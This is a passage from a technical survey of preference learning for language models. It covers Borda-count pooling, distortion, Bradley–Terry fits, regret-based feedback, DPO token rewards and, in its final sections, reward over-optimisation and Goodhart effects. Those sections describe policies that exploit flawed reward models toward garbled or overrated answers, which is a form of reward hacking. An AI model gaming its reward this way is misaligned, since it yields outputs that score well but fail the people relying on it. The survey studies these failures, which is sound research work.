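With more than two answers, the pooled reward follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. IPO uses this win rate as a reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward puts answers in the order of their Borda counts, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true of the pooled choices. They assume unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* has a short proof that also covers non-uniform sampling, provided the two answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

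(average predicted win rate of y) − (average observed win rate of y)

This is zero at the minimum, so the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rivals z equals the Borda count of y. That average rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher count must have the higher reward. The survey traces the equality back to Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry.

The theorem explains why the Bradley–Terry fit ranked E above D in Xing's example, although D won 60% of its comparisons with both E and F. Uneven attention produced those percentages there, but a divided population can produce them too:

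| Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | D | E | F |
| 12% | D | F | E |
| 40% | E | F | D |

The Borda counts are 57% for D, 59% for E and 34% for F. E scores highest even though most annotators think D is the best answer, because 40% think D is the worst and 88% put E first or second. The survey describes this as a preference for compromise answers over polarising ones, and notes the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers.

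The order also depends on which rivals the developer samples. If F makes up less than about 26% of them, D comes first. Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 48% pretended to prefer F to E, E's count would fall to 43% and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its percentile in each annotator's own utilities, averaged over annotators. Someone who cares enormously about the choice therefore counts the same as someone who hardly cares, because both place their best answer at the top of the same scale. In the table, Borda count agrees with mean utility if everyone values their three answers at 2, 1 and 0. If the people who favour D value it at 2.2 instead, the majority and mean utility (1.32 to 1.28) both favour D, but the fitted reward still puts E first.

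The pooled reward does follow mean utility when annotators' deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. These assumptions fit careless mistakes better than they fit the disagreement in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if each annotator picks the answer they value more, no deterministic algorithm can, in general, recover even the order of the mean utilities from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

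The Bradley–Terry model can fit preference data exactly and still rank answers differently from their mean utility. The running example's preference rates, 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C, could come from four groups with fixed rankings: 60% rank the answers A, B, C, 15% rank them B, A, C, 15% rank them A, C, B, and 10% rank them C, B, A. The model fits these rates exactly and gives the same rewards as before. Now suppose the last group values C at 20, B at 10 and A at 0, while everyone else values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0. Mean utility is then 2.15 for C, 1.90 for B and 1.65 for A, the reverse of the learned order.

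### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy, and take the largest value over all populations. A method that always found the best permitted policy would have a distortion of 1.

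The analysis assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks y over y′ with probability σ(c × [u(y) − u(y′)]), where c is the same for everyone and measures how consistently people choose. It covers a single prompt and an unlimited number of users. Any KL limit also applies to the best policy.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about c, at most of order c² | Grows at least exponentially with c |
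| Nash learning | About c/2 | About c/2 |
| Lower bound for any method, with one comparison per user | About c/2 | About c/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use a reward. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when annotators prefer its answer, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For D, E and F, that policy always gives D. When preferences form a cycle, it chooses randomly among several answers.

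In the worst case, no method does better than Nash learning when each user supplies one comparison. RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay near the reference policy, and its distortion has no bound in terms of c if the developer samples correlated pairs of answers. These results prove that some population causes such losses, but they don't show that real annotators do.

Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the opening case. Dividing the utilities by ten gives c = 10. The majority then values G at 0.1 and H at 0, while the minority values G at 0 and H at 1. Both methods choose G, for an average utility of 0.07, whereas H would give 0.30. The ratio is 4.3, close to the lower bound of 5 at this c.

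The ratio depends on where zero is set on each person's utility scale. If the majority valued G at 1 and H at 0.9, the choice probabilities and the 0.23 loss in average utility would stay the same. But the averages would be 0.70 and 0.93, a ratio of only 1.3.

### Lukewarm coffee

The density reading seems better suited to disagreement, because a distribution can have several peaks. If annotator i has the implicit preference distribution p_i and a share w_i of the comparisons, the natural target is the mixture Σ w_i p_i(y). An annotator who had this mixture as their own distribution would choose y over y′ with probability

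Σ w_i p_i(y) / Σ w_i [p_i(y) + p_i(y′)]

The pooled data instead contain each annotator's separate choices, which average to

Σ w_i · p_i(y) / [p_i(y) + p_i(y′)]

The two expressions are equal when there are only two possible answers, because p_i(y) + p_i(y′) is then 1 for every annotator, but they generally differ when there are more. The mixture's choice rule also averages the annotators' choice probabilities, but it weights each annotator by w_i [p_i(y) + p_i(y′)]. Someone who would rarely give either answer should therefore have little influence on the comparison between them, but in the pooled data that person's vote counts in full.

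Take two annotators who each supply half the comparisons, one fond of iced coffee and the other of hot.

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Second annotator | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Mixture of the two | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| exp(r) from pooled choices, rescaled | 32% | 37% | 32% |

The first annotator picks iced over lukewarm 86% of the time and the second 7% of the time, so lukewarm wins 54% of their pooled comparisons. It also wins 54% against hot coffee. The Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled percentages exactly and makes lukewarm the most likely drink, although neither annotator gives it a probability above 14%.

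Dumoulin and colleagues ran this experiment with temperature as a continuous variable. They reused the two humps from their earlier test, but assigned each to a different simulated annotator and did not record which annotator made each choice. The trained model put its probability between the humps, at temperatures neither annotator liked.

Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two of their language models as annotators, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones. Both annotators followed the length-normalised choice rule, and the training of the new model assumed the same rule. After training on 32,768 pairs, each judged by one of the two annotators at random, the new model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. As a control, they used a single annotator whose distribution was an equal mixture of the two. The trained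 model then produced both short and long sentences, as it should. The control rules out the training method as the cause and leaves the pooling of the two annotators' judgements, although all the annotators were simulated.

Preference matching has the same problem when it is used to represent minorities. Across the four groups in the running example, A is the favourite of 75% of annotators, B of 15% and C of 10%, but sampling in proportion to exp(r) gives them probabilities of 69%, 23% and 8%.

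Whether lukewarm coffee is a mistake depends on the reading. If the logarithms of each annotator's probabilities are utilities, lukewarm has a mean utility of −1.97, compared with −2.38 for both iced and hot, so a café that had to serve everyone the same drink should serve lukewarm. Under the density reading, the café should serve iced to some customers and hot to others, and lukewarm only rarely.

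### Comparing one person with another

To add up utilities, a developer needs to know that one unit is the same size for every annotator. The annotators don't need a common zero, since adding a constant to anyone's utilities doesn't affect which policy is best, but a difference in units can. If the minority's 10 units in the opening case are worth only 1 of the majority's, mean utility favours G by 0.4 instead of H by 2.3.

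Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply the unit, since it leaves each person's scale free. Other conventions do, but each involves a judgement:

- Borda count gives everyone the same scale from worst answer to best.
- Using each person's own log-odds treats consistent choosers as people who care more, although they may only be more careful.
- Willingness to pay uses money, which is worth more to some people than to others.

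If rewards are read as log-likelihoods, each annotator's preferences form a probability distribution that sums to one. The developer then only has to choose how much weight each annotator gets, and doesn't have to compare how strongly they feel. If the developer doesn't choose, annotators who label more comparisons get more weight.

On the evidence reading, resolving a disagreement means comparing how reliable the annotators are. If they judge the same fact independently, their log-likelihoods add. If seven annotators each have evidence of 1 for G and three each have evidence of 10 for H, the total favours H by 23, whereas the pooled fit slightly favours G. Adding is right only if the three are as well informed as their consistency suggests. Adding makes no sense for tastes, because one person's liking for iced coffee isn't evidence about what another person likes.

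### Limits of the reward model

The Borda theorem assumes a reward model that can give every answer its own number. If every annotator ranks one answer above another, such a model gives the preferred answer a higher reward, because that answer has a higher Borda count. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study models that can't give every answer its own number. They represent each answer by a list of numbers and treat principles, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as voters who score answers by weighted sums of those numbers. The reward is also a weighted sum of them. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best-fitting reward can then rank answer B above answer A even when every voter prefers A.

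Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a single voter and a reward whose weights have a fixed overall size. In a numerical version, three answers lie at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the voter weights the coordinates by 0.5 and 1. The voter's scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the voter slightly prefers the answer at (−0.01, 0.01) to the one at (0, 0). The best-fitting reward puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate, because that improves the fit on the two comparisons between distant answers. It scores the three answers at about 1, 0 and −0.01, which reverses the slight preference but adds almost nothing to the loss. When several voters disagree, the loss penalises large rewards on the disputed pairs, which can limit the weights in much the same way.

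Unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more if their parameters are suitably bounded.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that a richer representation of answers can make pooled preferences harder to fit with a single reward. The paper splits the loss above the lowest possible into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single reward can reproduce. In the paper's example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. A crude representation treats two of the answers as the same, so it predicts 50% for a pair that the data split 67% to 33%. A finer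 one separates all three and exposes the cycle, whose log-odds sum to 2.08 instead of the zero that a single reward requires.

In this example, though, the best prediction is 50% for every pair under both representations, so the total loss is the same and only its classification changes. Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated preferences and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Larger representations had lower embedding loss but higher agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

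Disagreement alone can't explain that minimum. A richer representation that keeps the old features can't worsen the best attainable fit, because the reward can ignore the new features. A higher total must come from restrictions on the reward, imperfect fitting, or a representation that drops old distinctions. The claim that a better representation reveals conflicts between annotators without resolving them is better supported.

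### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to record who made each choice. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the reward model an annotator's identity, or characteristics such as age and location if these predict preferences. Gölz and colleagues note that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to many comparisons from one user would recover that user's utilities up to a constant. A policy with access to this information can then recommend iced coffee to one user and hot coffee to another. If everyone must get the same answer, the developer still needs a common unit to combine the separate rewards.

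If the data doesn't record which annotator made each comparison, a developer can try to infer the groups of annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a mixture of two models to the anonymous coffee comparisons and recovered both annotators' distributions. The method requires knowing the number of groups in advance, and it failed in their sentence-length experiment.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the data anonymous and learn a distribution of rewards for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that y beats y′ with probability

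Φ( [μ(y) − μ(y′)] / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels. A wide distribution warns the developer that something unrecorded affects the choices, but it doesn't distinguish disagreement from careless mistakes. The formula also assumes that an annotator's opinions of the two answers vary independently. For G and H, the mean for G must still be higher, because G wins more than half the comparisons.

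The method was tested on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The trained reward models then scored pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
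| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Reward levels, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its learned distribution; learning the distribution didn't help by itself. Scoring this way lets a strong objection from one group outweigh approval from the rest. That suits harmful answers, but it would give a small group something close to a veto over answers that are harmless but polarising.

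Developers can also change which comparisons they collect or how much each one counts. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Even then, majority preferences can lose. They propose studying the reweighting of real datasets but don't prove that it works. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss with a guarantee for the separate problem of near-copies.

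Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. D would then come first. The method needs several annotators for each pair, and it ignores the size of the majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

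Offering several answers avoids part of the conflict. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let a model produce k answers and the user pick a favourite. They prove that a suitable policy can guarantee a k/(k + 1) chance, against any rival that gives a single answer, that a random user likes one of the k at least as much as the rival's. No method can guarantee more in general. The chance is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 91% for ten. Nash learning can't guarantee noticeably more than 50% however many answers it draws, because it may settle on the majority's favourite and repeat it. If the model offers both G and H, everyone in the opening case gets the answer they prefer, and nobody has to compare the minority's 10 units with the majority's 1.

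## When whole courses of action are compared

In every comparison so far, annotators judged finished answers. Developers also train robots and software agents on comparisons of segments, which are recordings of several consecutive steps. A segment often stops partway through a task, so an annotator can judge it by the reward the agent received during those steps or by how well the agent chose them. If annotators judge the choices, the fitted number is an advantage, a reinforcement learning quantity that can also be a log-probability.

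### Return, regret and advantage

At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The return of a segment is the sum of its rewards. The value V*(s) is the largest expected total reward the agent could still collect from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference:

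A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A segment's regret is the negated sum of its advantages, which is the expected reward lost through poor decisions.

Suppose a robot on a grid loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal four squares away. The best possible total from its starting square is −4.

| Segment | Return | Best total from the final square | Regret |
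|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two moves away from the goal | −2 | −6 | 4 |

After moving away, the robot can finish with −8 at best, which is 4 worse than necessary. Annotators who judge by return choose each segment half the time. If they judge by regret, and the difference in regret gives their log-odds, they choose the moves towards the goal in 98% of comparisons.

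When outcomes involve chance, regret depends on the decision, not on luck. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so annotators who judge by regret favour it even after watching it lose. If the prize falls to 9, they favour the safe action. Annotators who judge by return, without noise, rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss third at either prize, so their choices can't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

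Knox and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Comparisons of outcomes reveal an ordinal utility, but comparing decisions means comparing lotteries, which can reveal a cardinal one. Comparisons of decisions would therefore supply the evidence about gambles that the utility reading lacks when annotators compare single answers. However, the regret model assumes that annotators value gambles by their expected reward, so fitting it doesn't test that assumption.

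### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. The participants watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per move. They learned these payoffs and practised driving before comparing pairs of segments.

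On comparisons held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted modestly better than return, raising the typical probability assigned to a recorded choice from about 54% to 57%. Pairs with the same difference in return give stronger evidence for regret. In these pairs, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, which return alone can't explain.

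When there were few comparisons, rewards fitted with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the return model. With larger samples, both always did. The return model had done worse than random driving on the first batch of comparisons alone, so the researchers had collected a second batch specifically to help it.

The van's moves were deterministic, so the experiment can't show whether annotators judged the decisions or judged the outcomes, taking the final position into account. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat judging by outcomes in this way as a separate model, in which annotators score a segment by its return plus the change in value from its first state to its last. When outcomes are deterministic, this score equals the negative of the regret. In the gamble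 above, annotators who judge this way would prefer a lucky win to the safe action even if the gamble was worse on average.

### Fitting a reward to judgements of regret

Developers usually assume that annotators judge by return. They assign a number g(s, a) to each step and fit

P(first segment preferred) = σ(sum of g over the first − sum of g over the second)

If annotators judge by return, g is the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if annotators judge by regret, the same formula holds with g = A*, so the same training finds the optimal advantage. In the robot example, every move has a true reward of −1, but the fitted g is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away.

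A developer who mistakes A* for a reward will run reinforcement learning to maximise its total. This does no harm if A* is exact. The best action in every state scores zero, so the best possible total is also zero, and the agent gets it by always taking the best action. But the developer could get the same policy without further training or planning by acting greedily, which means taking the action with the highest A* at each step. This works because A* already includes each action's consequences for later rewards.

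The two approaches can differ when g is only an estimate. If the compared segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to g at every step doesn't change any predicted choice. A constant was harmless for single answers, but here the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the estimates are 1.5 too high, so that a move towards the goal scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Moving forward and back then adds 1 to the total each time, so an agent that maximises the total never reaches the goal, while a greedy agent still goes straight there.

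One remedy is to let some segments run past the end of the task. The agent then enters an absorbing state, which it can't leave and where each step counts as zero. A segment that reaches the goal in one move and then waits two steps contains the constant once, while a segment of three moves contains it three times, so the constant no longer cancels.

Knox and colleagues tried this on 30 randomly generated grids with segments of three steps. Including the extra steps greatly improved reinforcement learning on the fitted function but made no noticeable difference to greedy action. The best action's score moved closer to zero but did not always reach it, so some arbitrary bias towards or against finishing remained.

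They also compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, varying the number of comparisons, the segment length and whether the choices were noisy. Performance differed in only 75 runs. Their hypothesis about which approach would do better depended on whether the best policy finishes the task and whether any loop back to the same state has a positive total. It was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both approaches were nearly optimal.

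Reinforcement learning also needed less experience when it used the fitted function instead of the true reward, because an advantage shows immediately whether an action was good. This may explain why methods that assume return often work well even if people judge by regret. But a computer generated all the preferences in these experiments from regret, so the results don't show how people judge.

### When an advantage is also a log-probability

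Entropy-regularised control gives an agent α times the entropy of its policy at each step, in addition to the reward. If Q* and V* include these bonuses, the value of a state is

V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/α)

where the sum runs over all actions, and the optimal policy is π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α). Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

If the choice among A, B and C in the running example is treated as a single step with α = 1, the value is ln 13, or 2.565. Subtracting this value from the rewards gives advantages of −0.368, −1.466 and −2.565. Their exponentials are 69%, 23% and 8%, the same probabilities as in the density reading.

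The fitted function is therefore both a value, which measures how much the agent gives up by choosing an action, and a log-probability, which determines how often the optimal policy chooses that action. Variety is optimal here only because of the entropy bonus, so this doesn't settle how varied a policy should be.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the identity to train a policy without fitting a reward or running reinforcement learning. They replace each advantage in the regret model with α log π(a | s). Leaving out discounting of later steps, the loss for one comparison is

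loss = −log σ(α × [sum of log π over the chosen segment − sum of log π over the rejected one])

A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so a constant can't be added to every log-probability, and the never-ending loop disappears. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from annotators who follow the regret model. They also show that DPO is the special case where both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

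The preferences in tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks again came from computed regret. Contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the tasks when the robot received exact positions and each segment appeared in only one comparison. When the robot learned from images, training took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that fits a reward first. Results with 100 to 500 real human preferences were mixed. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 to that method's 89 on one simulated movement task, but 48 to its 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences for the second task didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

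The method also defines advantages differently from the van experiment, which provides the evidence for regret. The experiment used ordinary advantages, which are zero for every optimal action, but the method adds an entropy bonus. With this bonus, two equally good actions each have a probability of one half and an advantage of −0.693 at α = 1. A segment that passes through two such choices therefore scores −1.386, while a segment with only one possible action at each step scores zero. The model predicts that annotators will choose the second segment 80% of the time, although neither contains a mistake. A smaller α reduces the effect.

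### Reading an answer token by token

A language model also acts in steps. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same mathematics to DPO, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum of one term per token, and for the optimal policy each term is

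β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. The right-hand side is an advantage: the token's own reward plus the change in what the model can still achieve.

For example, suppose answers A, B and C are two tokens long, A and B share their first token, and the reference policy produces all three equally often. The reward arrives only at the end, and β = 1.

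| Token | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of A and B | 67% | 92% | 0.33 |
| Second token of A | 50% | 75% | 0.41 |
| Second token of B | 50% | 25% | −0.69 |
| First token of C | 33% | 8% | −1.47 |
| Second token of C | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A and B share a first token, which scores 0.33 because it rules out C, although it earns no reward. Adding up the token scores gives 0.73 for A, −0.37 for B and −1.47 for C. The gaps between successive totals are 1.10, as in the original rewards.

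For finished answers to the same prompt, the values of intermediate states cancel when the terms are added. Return and regret then predict the same choices, so a developer who trains on whole answers doesn't have to decide which one annotators use. But the developer can't tell from these comparisons how annotators would divide the reward among tokens. Moving reward from a later token to an earlier one leaves each answer's total, and therefore the optimal policy, unchanged.

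Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward under this kind of objective. Each token therefore has an advantage even in a model never trained on human preferences, and whether that advantage reflects anything annotators care about depends on the training. As a check, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and altered a correct summary to include a false salary and job title. The token scores identified both errors. This is encouraging, but the researchers inspected only a handful of examples and call the evidence qualitative.

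The token-level reading also connects searching for probable text with searching for high reward. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, answers became much longer and win rates fell.

It also helps explain why DPO often makes preferred answers less probable. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's answers, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Developers commonly train the reference policy on the preferred answers first. If it has learned their distribution, any change DPO makes to the policy lowers their average log-probability.

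### Choosing what annotators judge

The difference between return and regret matters again when a conversation has several turns. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form without saying which country they live in. If the assistant asks for the country, the user has no answer yet, but a correct one becomes possible. Annotators who judge only the immediate benefit would rate the question low, while annotators who judge by regret would rate it highly.

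Knox and colleagues note that standard RLHF picks each reply as if no later turns mattered. If the learned reward is a return, this is hard to justify in a conversation. If it is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct, because the score already takes later turns into account. This requires annotators to foresee where a reply will lead, which is difficult in subjects they don't know well.

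Recent papers on multi-step tasks respond to the problem differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids it by comparing complete attempts, but this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between return and regret, on the grounds that people can predict what is likely to follow a segment without knowing the optimal policy.

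Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to influence annotators so that their choices fit whichever model the developer has assumed. Showing people the computed return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the intended model, but this requires already knowing the reward. Training people to judge by one of the models also worked well on the original task. When people in a follow-up had to apply the training to a new task, it failed to bring their choices into line with one of the models, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question is the easiest option, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

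## How hard to optimise an imperfect reward, and towards what

Even if annotators judge exactly what a developer wants them to, the reward model will overrate some answers. Training raises the probability of answers with high learned rewards, whether those answers are good or just overrated.

In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, but one time in 10,000 it produces a garbled answer instead. No annotator has seen anything like the garbled answer. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it 5. The table shows the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective at several values of β.

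| | Share of garbled answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| β = 2 | 0.06% | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| β = 1 | 0.3% | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| β = 0.5 | 6.8% | 2.26 | 1.59 |
| β = 0.25 | 95.6% | 4.88 | −4.69 |

As β falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

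### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers need to know the true reward to see over-optimisation in a real system, and that would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score.

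The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b ln d)

The constant a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, where the divergence is about 6. The formula still held when they tried n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

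Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's error is normally distributed and independent of the true reward, an answer's expected true reward is a fixed fraction of its learned reward, with both measured from their averages. With equal variances, the fraction is one half. Expected true reward then rises half as much as learned reward, and further optimisation never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

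Their models are now old, but over-optimisation has persisted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished answers.

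Developers can update the reward model with new labels collected during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b d ln k to the final gold score. The gain may be small in practice. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only numerical scores from an expert model was over-optimised within 200 training steps in every round, even though each update corrected it. A proxy that also learned from the expert model's written feedback was much more robust.

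The most recent measurements concern how far a given amount of data allows a developer to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A developer who allows much less divergence than ln(pM) wastes data, and one who allows much more risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more units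 of divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n selection, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for that proxy. In either case, the returns from more data are small. Multiplying M by 500 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

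These experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, and a model supplied the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can differ from what they actually want, and that optimising against this difference is a further source of over-optimisation. A gold model can't reveal it, and this limit applies to both studies.

### A hedge or a prior

If r is a utility, the KL penalty guards against the reward model's errors, and the developer should reduce β as the reward model improves. With a perfect reward model, the penalty would be unnecessary. This view fits the rule that the permitted divergence should grow with the amount of data.

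If r/β is a log-likelihood, the reference policy is a prior, and it still applies when the likelihood is known accurately. Suppose a developer collects a hundred times as many comparisons of A, B and C, and the percentages stay at 75%, 75% and 90%. The developer now knows the rewards almost exactly, but they are still 2.197, 1.099 and 0. Someone using the penalty to hedge against errors in the reward would lower β and move towards always giving A. Someone updating a uniform prior at β = 1 would keep giving A 69% of the time, because the extra comparisons made the likelihoods more precise without making them more extreme. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* can therefore recommend a penalty even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

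Having a prior doesn't prevent over-optimisation, however, because a Bayesian update on a mistaken likelihood gives a mistaken posterior. Every policy in the first table is an exact posterior for its β, including the one whose output is garbled 96% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by varying its weight in reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty let the policy earn more learned reward at the same divergence, but no more gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result doesn't undermine the view of the penalty as a hedge, since stopping early is also a hedge and takes less compute. It fits less well with the evidence reading. The posterior is the policy with the highest learned reward for its divergence, so the penalised runs came closer to a posterior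 than the others did, yet they earned no more gold reward at the same divergence.

It is also unclear whether a run that stops early performs a Bayesian update at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the mathematical equivalence extends to this case, but adds that results that hold in the limit are only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

Another finding by Gao and colleagues fits the idea of a prior better. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, yet both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. One hypothesis they offer is that RLHF updates a prior and that a larger model starts with a more accurate one, though two model sizes are too few to establish this.

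### How heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may fail to limit the damage from a wrong reward, which is the least a hedge should do. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than exp(−kx) for every positive k.

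Suppose the errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, with an average of zero under the reference policy. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and let q(t) be the chance that the reference policy produces an answer with a learned reward above t.
2. Build a new policy that produces such answers with probability c/t, for some fixed c, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.
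3. These answers contribute at least t × c/t = c to the expected reward, however high the threshold is.
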